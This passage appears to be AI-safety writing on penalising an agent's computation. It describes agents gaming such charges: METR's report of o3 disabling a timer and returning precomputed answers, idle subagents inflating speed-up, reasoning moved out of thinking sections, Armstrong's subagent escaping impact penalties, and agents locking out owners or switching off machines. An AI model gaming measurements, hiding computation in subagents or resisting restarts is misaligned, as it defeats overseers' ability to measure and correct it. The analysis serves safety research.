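Moonshot also limits how many steps the agents may take, but it counts only what it calls critical steps. The main agent's steps all count. When several subagents work at the same time, only the one that takes the most steps counts:

critical steps = main agent's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent in each group

This measures how long the user waits, assuming every step takes equally long. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure and also counts total work by adding up every agent's steps.

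Suppose the van's agent has to plan a round that would take it 60 steps alone. It could pass the whole job to one subagent, or divide the city into four or twelve districts and give each its own subagent. Dividing the city creates extra work, because every subagent has to read the road map and the district plans have to be joined.

| Way of working | Main agent's own steps | Subagents' steps | Critical steps | Total steps |
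|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 | none | 60 | 60 |
| One subagent does everything | 2 | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| Four subagents | 8 | 20, 18, 16 and 14 | 28 | 76 |
| Twelve subagents | 10 | 12 each | 22 | 154 |

With twelve subagents, the critical steps fall by almost two thirds, while total steps rise to more than two and a half times the original number. Penalising total steps gives the agent a reason to work alone, penalising critical steps favours using twelve subagents, and penalising only the main agent's own steps favours passing the entire job to one subagent. Moonshot's choice makes sense for a company that wants fast answers, but it would be a mistake for a designer who wants a lazy agent, since the agent could do any amount of work in parallel.

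Real systems vary widely in how much time they save by working in parallel. *Kimi K2.5* reports that subagents made broad searches up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. In the systems that Wu and colleagues tested on BrowseComp, total steps were only 1.35 to 1.71 times the critical steps. Running more subagents at once doesn't reliably save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time.

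A fall in the counted figure is also weak evidence that a model is avoiding a penalty. Wu and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers, with no penalty on tokens, steps or time. Compared with the model they started from, critical steps per question still fell from 251 to 244, while tokens rose from 330,700 to 336,900. These changes are small, but they go in the directions we would expect if the model were evading a penalty on critical steps.

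### Changing the clock instead of the program

AI models have tampered with the measurement of a program's running time when asked to make the program fast. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 such a task. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 submitted a program that did none of the calculation. It returned an answer that the scoring system had already computed, and it stopped the system from measuring the real running time, so the program seemed to take almost no time.

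How often models cheated depended heavily on the task. An early version of o3 cheated in some way in 0.7% of its runs on METR's general set of software tasks, but in every run on one research-engineering task. METR suggests that models may have cheated more on the research tasks because they could read the whole scoring program there. The 0.7% figure may be too low because METR may have missed some cases.

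Misunderstanding doesn't explain the first case. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On another optimisation task, telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that mattered in the real world. People paid to do METR's tasks cheated far less, although a few started their clocks late.

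Newer models have done similar things on GSO, a set of tasks in which models have to make existing software run faster. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a later forum post, reports a growing number of cases in which leading models exploited the evaluation instead of improving the code.

In all of these cases, the measured time was the running time of a program the model had written, and the model's own thinking was not penalised. The cases still matter for the 2015 proposal because a computation penalty needs a meter. If planning the careful round takes 500 units and resetting the meter takes 5, an agent whose only goal is a low reading does best to reset the meter if it can reach it. METR's cases show that a model can find that kind of solution without anyone suggesting it.

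Moonshot's idle subagents were a way of gaming speed-up, a measure of efficiency that developers often report. Speed-up is the total steps divided by the critical steps. With four subagents, the van's agent has a speed-up of 76/28, or 2.7. If it starts four more that do 20 pointless steps each, the total rises to 156 while the critical steps stay at 28. The speed-up then roughly doubles to 5.6, though the plan is no better and isn't finished any sooner.

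### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Some developers want a reasoning model to skip its marked thinking section on easy questions, so they give a larger reward for a correct reply without one. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can collect the larger reward while still reasoning at length. The training program checks only how the reply begins, so the model can close the thinking section at once and do its reasoning in the answer.

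Under the initial reward, a reply without the section scores 2 if correct and -1 if wrong, while a reply with it scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it reasons at length and 50% of the time when it doesn't.

| What the model does | Chance of being right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in the thinking section | 90% | 0.9 |
| Answers without reasoning | 50% | 0.5 |
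| Skips the section and reasons in the answer | 90% | 1.7 |

Gan and colleagues examined a model from the first training stage of AutoThink, an earlier method that rewards skipping the thinking section without any safeguard. On AIME 2024 problems, the model's "non-thinking" replies averaged 10,845 tokens and its thinking replies 11,976, so skipping the section saved hardly any computation.

Their remedy is to cap the length of non-thinking replies separately for each question. The cap is twice the average length of the text that follows the thinking section in the model's thinking replies. A non-thinking reply over the cap scores −2, even if it is correct. After this training, non-thinking replies on AIME 2024 averaged 995 tokens and made up only 1.7% of replies, compared with 22.8% for the AutoThink model. Once long non-thinking replies no longer earned the bonus, the model mostly reasoned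 in the thinking section and went without it. A rival method with one cap for all questions worked less well, with non-thinking replies on the same problems still averaging about 4,100 to 6,500 tokens.

A penalty on the whole reply still counts any reasoning that a model moves out of the thinking section. The models that Ling and colleagues trained with such a penalty also dropped the thinking section on most school problems, but moving the reasoning elsewhere in the reply would not have reduced the penalty.

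Reasoning can also spread into the answer when no reward favours hiding it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three models with up to 8 billion parameters while their thinking mode was switched off. As accuracy improved, the replies became longer and more reflective, and the models' internal activity became more like their activity in thinking mode. The training signal tended to favour replies that resembled thinking, which seems enough to explain the change. *Thinking Leakage* notes that other researchers had read it as a hidden ability being unlocked, although the model could already use that ability with its thinking mode switched on.

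These internal measurements don't show a model reasoning silently to save tokens, because the text grew longer at the same time. A standard language model also does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it can do little extra computation without writing more. It could use the computation for each token more effectively, and a token count would not show that.

Running code lets a model do far more uncounted computation. For example, a model could write 50 tokens of code that compare ten million delivery rounds. A length penalty would apply to the 50 tokens but not to the running time, which would have to be measured separately. None of the experiments described here tests whether a length penalty makes models rely more on code.

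### Does a charge on its own computation make an agent delegate?

To show that an agent delegates to avoid a penalty, researchers would have to vary the penalty and see whether delegation changes with it. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to doing this. Its agent works in a main thread and can open a branch for a subtask. The same model works in the branch, using a separate stretch of text, and only a short summary returns to the main thread.

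The training penalises a long main thread. Normally, every token the agent writes in a successful run gets a credit of 1. If the main thread fills more than half of the model's context window, its tokens get 0 instead, except in turns that open a branch. Branches lose no credit for length. Tokens in a branch get 0.8 if it strays from its subtask, and tokens in a turn with a failed tool call get 0.

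Sun and colleagues also trained the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning, without these penalties, which makes a useful comparison. These are the averages on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents:

| Training | Tokens in main thread | Branches | Tool calls | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,195 | 3.51 | 12.9 | 42.0% |
| Without the penalties | 22,285 | 3.88 | 16.0 | 56.7% |
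| With the penalties | 7,752 | 4.98 | 19.2 | 62.0% |

With the penalties, the agent opened more branches and made more tool calls, but the main thread was about 65% shorter, so a designer who looked only at that thread would have concluded that the agent was doing less. The full run still came to more than 100,000 tokens. On the hardest questions, the agent's output grew during training from about 100,000 tokens to over 160,000.

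This shows that training can move computation from a penalised place to an unpenalised one, but not that a model will look for such a place, because Sun and colleagues wanted the work to move and gave the agent a tool for moving it. They tested the main-thread penalty at only one strength and combined it with two other penalties, so we can't tell how much of the change it caused. Some branches would have been worth opening without the penalty, since a shorter main thread helps the model keep track of a long task.

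None of the experiments described here varies the penalty on an agent's own computation and records how much it delegates. A team could do this by having an agent plan delivery rounds. The agent would gain points for each kilometre saved, lose points for each token it wrote, and be able to pass the job to a copy of itself. The team would use a copy because an agent might sensibly pass work to a better planner even if nothing were penalised. At each of several penalty rates, the team would run the experiment twice, once penalising only the first agent's tokens and once penalising both agents' tokens equally. If the agent delegated more only when the copy's tokens were not penalised, the most likely reason would be the penalty.

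The range of prices would need some care. In the ticket model, an agent's net gain is 1 − √(2c) if it searches for itself and about 1 − mc if it spends m steps on setting up an uncharged subagent. If setting one up takes 20 steps, the figures are:

| Price per step | Searching for itself | Delegating | Advantage of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 | about 1 | none |
| 0.00125 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.025 |
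| 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.9 | none |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

As the penalty increases, delegation should rise at first and then fall, because writing instructions for the subagent is penalised too. A team that compared only penalties of zero and 0.02 could find no extra delegation and wrongly conclude that the agent would never try to avoid the penalty.

The team could run one version in which it only tells the agent the penalty for computation, and another in which it trains a separate agent at each penalty. The first would test whether present models work out for themselves that delegating saves points. The second would test what they learn from training, but an agent might learn only to call the copy more often. To check whether it had learned something broader, the team could then replace the copy with a tool for running code that the agent had never had in training. If agents trained at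 a higher penalty moved more of their planning into that tool than agents trained at a penalty of zero, they would have learned to look for uncounted computation in a new place.

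## Can the charge be made to cover work done by subagents?

Suppose the uncounted route planner is now a remote program that the van's agent can hire. As before, the agent uses 20 units of its own computation and the program uses 500. At 0.05 points per unit, hiring the program scores 59 points, while planning the rough round scores 49.9. A designer could try to remove this advantage by forbidding subagents, by penalising all the computation the agent causes, by penalising all the computation in a region, or by limiting the hardware from outside.

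### Forbidding subagents

Banning subagents requires defining them, and Armstrong thought a subagent "almost impossible to define". He asked in *The subagent problem is really hard* whether the word covers a corporation, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, or a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. An idea that spreads from person to person might turn all of humanity into the AI's subagents.

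The best definition he had found was a reactive intelligence that can plan. Such an intelligence can be detected because it changes what would otherwise have happened, for example by deflecting a meteor on its way to Earth. But an AI under a ban would program its subagents not to react in whatever way the ban described. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong (2016) gave the example of a rule that the AI must have little influence once it stops running. This rule gives the AI a reason to build powerful subagents that carefully undo their earlier influence if anyone destroys the AI.

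Armstrong's 2015 post *Detecting agents and subagents* proposes identifying an agent by its importance instead. Of everything that exists in a region when an AI starts up, the agent is whatever part would be most valuable to know about or to change. To make this more precise, he imagined a system whose only goal is to gather resources. It sees every detail of the region but can pass only a little information to a copy of itself, which will then act on that information. If there were a powerful rival in the region, the system would almost certainly tell the copy about it.

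Creating a subagent would then show up as a sudden shift in importance from one place to another. Finding either the AI or its subagent is also evidence of the other, so knowing about both is worth less than the two facts' separate values added together. For example, if each fact alone were worth 10 points to the resource gatherer, the two together might be worth 12. The test could also show whether the AI still controls its subagent, because if it does, changing the AI's goal would still make a large difference.

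An AI could try to fool the test by calculating a scrambled number from the positions of all the atoms in the solar system and acting on the result, which would make every atom important. Armstrong proposed checking whether the atoms would still matter without the AI. He accepted that the definition was underspecified and could pick out something important that isn't an agent. A commenter said it really defines powerful things. The definition is therefore a poor basis for a computation charge. The hired planner does 500 units of work but barely affects the future, so the test would miss it, though it might well detect a program that had seized every traffic light in the city.

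In 2016 Armstrong tried to define subagents by how much information they process. In his example, an AI wants a paperclip that is behind one of 100 doors, and opening any door seals the others. Somebody will announce the right door while the AI is asleep, so the AI programs a robot to fetch the paperclip. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, whereas one that understands the announcement always succeeds. An observer could therefore use the robot's success rate to judge how much information it processes.

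The grading gets harder when a guard blocks the doors. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to aim, and one with neither has to talk its way past. All three may get the paperclip, so success alone doesn't show how much each robot computed. Armstrong expected the definition to fail "without something more". *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) develops a similar idea, but offers only a condition that every agent must meet, which can rule out some systems but can't confirm that any of the rest is an agent.

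### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a testable definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares and chooses to go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left gets it 30% of the time. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it starts going left. A rock blocking a pipe would not move if the pipe became wider, so it is not an agent.

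If the van's owner began to award points for longer rounds, the van's agent would respond by hiring a different program, but the hired planner would go on producing short rounds, because that is all it does. By this test the planner isn't an agent, so a ban on subagents would not cover it. Kenton and colleagues say the same of thermostats, which count as agents only together with the designers who would have built them differently. A trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent either, although its training process is. An AI could therefore comply with the ban by using finished programs, however capable they were.

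The method also has trouble telling apart agents that share a goal. When a human and a robot work for the same utility, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error to fix. This error would hide the most worrying subagent, one with exactly the AI's own goal, from someone enforcing a ban on subagents. It might help someone who wants to add up the computation done for one goal, though a subagent with a slightly different goal could still count as separate.

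The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency in general depends on such choices, because somebody has to decide where the system ends, which causes to consider, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. If the boundary includes both the van's agent and the remote planner, they are one system, and a ban on subagents doesn't apply to the planner.

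In a comment on Armstrong's 2016 post, Alex Mennen suspected that preventing a superintelligence from creating subagents would be much harder than designing controls that give it no reason to create any, and Armstrong shared this suspicion. A charge on delegated work would be a control that removes the reason to create subagents.

### Charging for all the computation the agent causes

If the charge also covers the hired program, the careful round uses 520 units and loses 26 points, which leaves 34, so the agent plans the rough round itself. It would still hire a program that needed only 100 units for the careful round, because that would leave 54 points after the charge for all the work. The designer then has to decide which computation the agent caused, but not what counts as a subagent.

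An obvious test is how much less computation there would have been if the agent had done nothing. This counts the hired planner's work, but also the owner's thoughts on reading the plan, the calls that customers make to rearrange their afternoons, and any work by a rival firm that studies the route. If human thought counts, the agent loses points whenever a plan makes the owner stop and think, so it does best to send plans that nobody questions. Leaving human thought out lets the agent save points by getting the owner's staff to compare the routes.

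Shared causes are another difficulty. Suppose two agents request the same plan, and either request would be enough to run a program that uses 500 units of computation. If one agent had not made its request, the program would still have run, so the test charges neither of them. If the program instead needs a request from one agent and approval from the other, the test charges each of them for 500 units, or 1,000 in all. The designer could divide the charge equally among the agents involved, but then an agent could reduce its own charge from 500 units to 5 by persuading 99 others to join its request.

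*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. It also describes a "confused deputy", an agent with special permissions that acts for an agent lacking those permissions because it believes the request is legitimate. The van's agent could exploit a confused deputy that has a generous computing budget.

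The law has a narrower test for when one person acts for another. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that both must agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A charge based on this test would cover a human planner the agent hired, but not customers who only read the timetable. It also would not cover someone who planned the route after a hint from the agent, believing the idea was their own. Software doesn't agree to anything, so for the remote program the designer would have to rely on control alone. The agent could then avoid the charge by giving up control, for instance by releasing a program that plans delivery rounds and takes no further orders.

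On a single computer, a designer could charge the agent for every program it starts, and for every program that those programs start. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a tool that uses records of which program started which to find AI agents on company computers. One of its rules looks for a program that communicates with a language model and has started a command shell, directly or through other programs. The rule misses agents that edit files or send web requests from within their own program, because they start no shell, so the tool needs other evidence to detect them. A computation charge based on such records would miss work done on somebody else's computer, unless that computer reported what it did.

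### Charging for everything in a region

A designer could avoid the question of who caused what by charging for all the computation in a region, whoever does it. Suppose the region is the depot, where the office machines will use 1,000 units while the agent prepares the round. The agent can switch them off using 10 units of its own, and the remote program is outside the depot. At 0.05 points per unit, the options are:

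| What the agent does | Computation in the depot | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the careful round itself | 1,500 units | −15 points |
| Plans the rough round itself | 1,002 units | −0.1 points |
| Hires the remote program | 1,020 units | 9 points |
| Switches off the office machines, plans the rough round | 12 units | 49.4 points |
| Switches off the office machines, hires the remote program | 30 units | 58.5 points |

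The agent's best option disrupts the office and still escapes the charge. If the designer extends the region to include the remote program, the agent has a reason to switch off more machines. If the region covered the whole Earth, the agent would have nowhere to hide the work, but it would have a reason to shut down every data centre it could reach.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kind of interference under a different penalty. The agent lost points for irreversible changes since the start, including changes that other people made. In one small test world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry human. The agent could reach its goal just as fast without disturbing the dish, but it took the sushi off the belt because the human eating it would have been an irreversible change.

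Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that motive, since the human would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it introduces a problem that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Suppose an agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a change. The agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

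A regional computation charge also allows a form of offsetting. Suppose the designer charges only for the difference between the depot's total and the 1,000 units it would have used without the agent. The agent could use 10 units to switch off machines that would have used 510, then use 500 to plan the careful round. The total is still 1,000, so the charge is zero and the agent scores 60 points. The designer could detect this by comparing each machine separately, but would have to predict what every machine would have done without the agent.

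Charging for energy would include computation on machines that no cycle counter covers. It would also include heating the depot and driving the van, and a more efficient chip would let the agent compute more for the same charge. A broader measure is negentropy, roughly the order in the physical world that any working machine uses up, which would apply even to Armstrong's rocks and water. Armstrong expected subagents to evade a limit on the AI's own use of negentropy, as they would a limit on cycles. Charging for all the negentropy used in a region would include what subagents used there, but would still give the agent reasons to shut down its neighbours and send work outside the region.

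### Metering the hardware from outside

The designer could limit how much the agent's machine can compute instead of changing the agent's goal. If a separate device cut the power at 100 units, the agent couldn't plan the careful round itself. Enforcing this cap doesn't require anyone to work out what the agent caused or what would have happened without it. But hiring the remote program takes only 20 units, so the cap works only if the designer also controls what the agent can send out.

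One method Armstrong lists for preventing subagents is to limit an AI's outputs to a fixed set. The van's agent, for example, might be able to output only the order in which to visit 60 addresses, so it could not send a request to the remote program. The addresses can be ordered in about 8 × 10⁸¹ ways, so each list could in principle carry 272 bits of hidden information, enough for 34 characters of text. A hidden message matters only if a person or program decodes it and acts on it.

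An outside limit interferes more with the agent's work when its job is broader. An agent that runs a company has to write to people and use other firms' software, and either could lead to uncounted computation. Companies that rent out computers could meter their own machines and send the totals to the designer, but they would again need to know which customers were working for the agent.

The capped agent is still a maximiser, so it gains by getting round the cap. In an exchange under *The subagent problem is really hard*, one participant could see no way to give an AI a motive not to create another superintelligence, but thought physical restrictions were more likely to work. Such restrictions must hold against every attempt to get round them, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the meter. In METR's test, o3 disabled the timer.

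### Armstrong's second robot

The closest formal study concerns impact penalties, which lower an agent's score for changing the world or gaining power over it. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, from February 2020, works through several by hand on a small grid. A robot gets a reward when any robot first steps on a blue button, and the reward shrinks with every turn. At 10% a turn (a figure chosen here for illustration), the reward after n turns is 0.9ⁿ times its initial value.

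The penalty depends on the robot's power, defined as how much it could earn if it abandoned its task and headed for a red button. Reaching the button would earn a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each turn it takes to get there. The robot starts eight turns away, so its power is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Three turns away, its power would be 0.73, and it would lose points in proportion to the difference of 0.30.

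The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. Under a heavy penalty, the robot does best to take a winding corridor, which takes 28 turns and makes the reward worth 0.05. But it could also assemble a second robot from parts lying nearby:

1. The first robot builds the second without legs.
2. It gives the second robot a program that is hard to change. The program is to do nothing as long as the first robot is heading for the red button, and otherwise to do as it pleases within certain limits.
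3. It attaches the legs and then stands still.
4. The second robot takes the short route and reaches the blue button in nine turns.

If building the second robot takes five turns, the reward arrives after 14 turns and is worth 0.23. Building it is worthwhile if that takes fewer than 19 turns. There is no penalty even when the second robot is one step from the red button, because the formula depends only on what the first robot could do. The first robot would still need eight turns, since the second would not help it.

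The trick requires the first robot to give up some control. If the second robot obeyed its command to go south, the first robot could get the red button pressed in one turn. Its power would then rise to 0.9, and the penalty would apply.

### Where the impact penalty holds

How far the second robot escapes the restriction depends on what the penalty compares the world with. The steps above assume a comparison with a world in which the first robot never acted, and under that comparison the second robot cannot freely step on the red button. If the short route led over it, the first robot could get the button pressed just by waiting, so its measured power would rise towards 1. The penalty therefore still restricts reaching the red button, but no longer restricts being able to reach it.

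Krakovna and colleagues preferred to compare each step with a world in which the agent skipped only its latest action, which removes the motive for offsetting. But this comparison lets the second robot escape the penalty completely. Once the first robot stands still, skipping its latest action changes nothing, so there is no penalty whatever the second robot does. The second robot only has to wait two turns after activation, to avoid affecting the first robot's measured power while the penalty still applies.

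Krakovna and colleagues also project both worlds forward to catch delayed effects. If the projection assumes that the first robot acts in some particular way, the second robot can behave well when it sees the first acting that way and do as it pleases otherwise. If the projection assumes that the first robot does nothing, the second robot is never completely free, because the first robot really does do nothing.

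A penalty for losing power is harder to avoid by using a subagent. In Armstrong's example, the first robot has the only pair of legs and starts 15 turns from the red button, with a power of 0.21. If it gives its legs to an independent robot, its power falls to zero and it is penalised for the loss. It can avoid this penalty by giving them to an obedient robot, which it could still order to the button. Armstrong concludes that, when the baseline is the agent never acting, a subagent mostly defeats attainable utility, a measure meant to keep an agent from gaining power. A subagent doesn't defeat relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder for it to reach.

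The first robot may not need a second one. If it could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could take the short route without ever being able to reach the red button. These are thought experiments in tiny worlds. A realistic penalty would use many measures of power at once, but Armstrong argues that a capable subagent could satisfy the extra constraints too.

### What carries over to computation

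A computation charge has the same weakness if its formula refers to one particular agent. Armstrong considered adding the second robot's power to the penalty, but that would require a way to identify subagents. The first robot might set a boulder rolling instead of using a second robot. The boulder's momentum would keep it from turning towards the red button, just as a fixed program keeps a robot from doing so. A designer who tried to add up delegated computation would face the same problem with a program that the agent started but no longer directs.

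A charge for computation is easier to escape than Armstrong's penalty on power in one respect. Armstrong's robot has to give up control of the second robot, because anything it could order the second robot to do counts as its own power. The van's agent can hire a planner and direct every step of its work, because the counter registers only the cycles that the agent itself uses. If the designer charged for all the computation the agent controls, the agent would have to give up control to avoid the charge. Some agents would not find that worthwhile, but the van's agent probably would, since a route planner needs no supervision.

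The gridworld results also favour penalties that measure the world instead of one agent's abilities and compare it with a world in which the agent never acted, because a second robot does not neutralise them. The equivalent for computation is to charge the agent for the difference between what a region uses and what it would have used without the agent. If the region included the remote planner, the planner's 500 units would count even if the agent released it and then did nothing more. A charge that compared only the latest step would miss those units, unless it also projected the effects of starting the planner. Under the regional charge, however, the agent could still offset its own computation by switching off other people's machines.

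## Does an agent that computes little also change little in the world?

If a designer penalised an agent for all the computation its plans use, wherever it happens, the agent would compute little. But the penalty is meant to stop the agent from seizing money, computers or traffic lights, and it does that only if such plans take more computation than harmless ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar intuition behind attempts to make agents optimise less strongly, namely that it takes more optimisation pressure to discover how to game a reward than to discover the behaviour the designers want.

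### Effort in choosing and size of effect

An agent can put a lot of effort or very little into choosing an action, and in either case the action's effect can be large or small.

| | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Little computation** | The van's rough round | One line of code that erases a hospital's records |
| **Much computation** | A chess move found by hours of search | A new drug designed by simulating millions of molecules |

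An agent can compute little and still change a lot. A chess program can examine billions of positions before moving one pawn, while a command that erases records can be short and take almost no planning to run. A penalty on computation discourages the chess search far more than the deletion, so it isn't the anti-optimised design Armstrong wanted, in which the drastic option always scores worse.

Large effects probably require a lot of computation in some cases. To take power from people who are trying to prevent it, an agent would need a plan that survives their resistance, and it would have to think hard to find one. A computation penalty gives some protection against plans like that, but very little when an agent can cause a large effect in one step and nobody is trying to stop it.

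### Plans that take little computation to find and carry out

Ideally, the penalty would affect only how hard the agent searches, not how it ranks plans. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* questions whether this is practical, because deliberation and execution are hard to separate in a real system. A penalty on total computation favours plans that are simple and quick to carry out, including some drastic ones.

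In the self-driving version of the delivery example, the careful round takes 6,500 units of computation, with 500 for planning and 6,000 for driving. Suppose the agent can take over the city's traffic lights using another 500 units. With every light green, the van needs 40 units per kilometre instead of 60, so the total falls to 5,000. Without a penalty on computation, both plans score 60 points, because only distance counts, and the agent has no reason to touch the lights. With a penalty of 0.005 points per unit, the round scores 27.5 points without the takeover and 35 with it. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to take over the lights, which is what it was supposed to prevent.

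Kinniment suggested designing systems so that carrying out a plan takes little computation, or about the same amount for every plan. If a human did the driving in this example, green lights would no longer save the agent any computation, so it would lose the motive. The penalty would still favour simple plans, because they take less computation to think about. If the agent searches mildly enough only under a high penalty, this bias could be large, and the designer can't adjust either the bias or the mildness of the search without changing the other.

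Training can also make a far-reaching plan easy to find. People have written at length about bribery, blackmail, fraud and coups, and a language model trained on that writing may be able to outline such a plan in a few hundred tokens. The training computation happened before the penalty applied, so it is not counted. A gentler plan that suits the particular situation may not have been written down, so the agent would have to work it out and be penalised for the extra computation. Kinniment listed the role of training computation among the post's open questions.

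Checking for harm also takes computation. Suppose a route has a 1% chance of blocking an ambulance, and the agent's goal subtracts 5 points if that happens. Checking takes 10 units of computation and lets the agent avoid the problem. The check is worth 0.05 points on average, so the agent makes it only if the penalty is below 0.005 points per unit. Above that, the agent does best not to check, even though its goal counts the harm.

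### The same penalty on a more capable agent

Laziness restrains an agent less as it gets smarter, and the If Anyone Builds It page on laziness makes the same point about resources. An instruction to transfer 100 million dollars takes no more tokens than one to transfer 100 dollars.

A more skilful agent may also need less computation for each plan it considers. In the ticket model, let k be the units of computation an agent uses to think of one plan and evaluate it, and λ the price per unit, so that each draw costs kλ. The agent stops at 1 − √(2kλ) after 1/√(2kλ) draws on average. The total computation is therefore

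k/√(2kλ) = √(k/(2λ))

| | Units per plan | Price per plan | Stopping threshold | Plans considered | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 100 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 500 units |
| More efficient successor | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 50 units |

The penalty is 0.0002 points per unit in both rows. The successor considers ten times as many plans and accepts only a much better one, yet its measured computation is 90% lower. A designer who looked only at total computation would conclude that the successor was lazier. To bring the threshold back to 0.8, the designer would have to know how much more efficient the agent had become and raise the penalty a hundredfold.

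### When the penalty makes stopping attractive

Kinniment's puzzle-solving agent may switch itself off when more computation isn't worth the penalty. This is the benign form of what the post calls auto shutdown, in which the machine only stops running.

The penalty becomes harmful when somebody can make the agent compute again. Suppose the van's agent has planned its round but still loses 0.05 points for every unit of computation it uses. The owner restarts it every morning to ask questions, and each restart uses 100 units. Over a year, the agent would lose 1,825 points from these restarts. If it can lock the owner out using 1,000 units, it loses only 50 points, so it scores better by doing that and then switching itself off. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to prevent further requests, including a request to undo what it has done.

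A designer could remove this motive by ending the agent's scoring at its first shutdown. The agent would then have no reason to guard against a restart, but it would have a reason to shut down quickly. If the penalty for computation is high enough, it may do so even when that leads to a bad outcome.

The chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a well-known example of this. A robot moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall on one square. It starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The robot loses points for every step until it leaves, and the best policy depends on the size of this penalty.

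| Points lost per step | What the robot does best to do |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.0221 | Takes no risk of the bad exit, even if it bumps into a wall many times |
| 0.04 | Mostly takes the long, safe way round |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Takes the shortest route to the good exit and risks slipping into the bad one |
| More than 1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even the bad one |

The table leaves out several policies for the ranges in between. The good exit is five moves from the start and the bad one is four. Since a move succeeds 80% of the time, one more square takes 1.25 attempts on average. At a penalty of 1.6 points per attempt, that comes to 2 points, exactly the difference in reward between the exits. Sideways slips move the true threshold a little. The book gives 1.6284, but solving its equations again gives about 1.65. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, draws the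 policy square by square and shows that when the penalty is above the threshold, the robot walks straight from the start to the bad exit.

Russell and Norvig describe a robot that loses points for moving but not for thinking. As the penalty rises, the robot first hurries, then takes serious risks, and finally accepts a bad result to end the task sooner. A penalty on total computation has the same effect if every move takes computation. This is not the relaxed behaviour people imagine when they talk about a lazy AI. For example, a self-driving van might be able to end its round only by finishing or crashing. It would then score higher by crashing whenever the rest of the drive would lose it more points than the crash.

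### Penalising effects instead

An impact penalty, like those in Armstrong's gridworld, applies to the one-line deletion however little thought went into it. Its effect depends heavily on how the designer measures change. Krakovna and colleagues considered measuring only whether the agent could still return the world to its baseline state. Any irreversible act sends that measure to its maximum of 1, so breaking a vase counts as much as wrecking a power station, and an agent that has already broken a vase gets no further penalty for additional damage. Their relative reachability measure instead averages how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach. If breaking the vase puts 10 of 1,000 states out of reach, the measure is 0.01, and if wrecking the power station puts 600 out of reach, it is 0.6.

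This penalty limits the effects in the right-hand column of the first table, which a computation penalty doesn't do, but it takes much more to specify. The designer has to choose a baseline, and nobody can list every state of the real world, so any practical version has to approximate. It also penalises large changes that people want. For example, an agent that wiped out malaria would make every state with malaria harder to reach. Subagents defeat some versions of the penalty, as with Armstrong's second robot.

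### Choosing at random among the better options

The case for Taylor's quantiliser starts from a goal that leaves something out. The abstract of her paper, reproduced in *New paper* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, describes a maximiser whose goal is to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser instead picks at random from the top fraction q of its baseline plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, whereas hard optimisation might select only bad options.

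Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows how the limit on each plan's probability, at most 1/q times its baseline value, leads to a guarantee about harm. If the baseline plans do hidden harm worth k points on average, meaning harm that the agent's goal leaves out, then

expected hidden harm of the quantiliser ≤ k/q

If the rounds that human drivers choose do 0.2 points of hidden harm on average, a quantiliser that picks from the best 10% does at most 2 points on average, and one that picks from the best 1% does at most 20. Lowering q gives the designer better rounds but a weaker limit on hidden harm.

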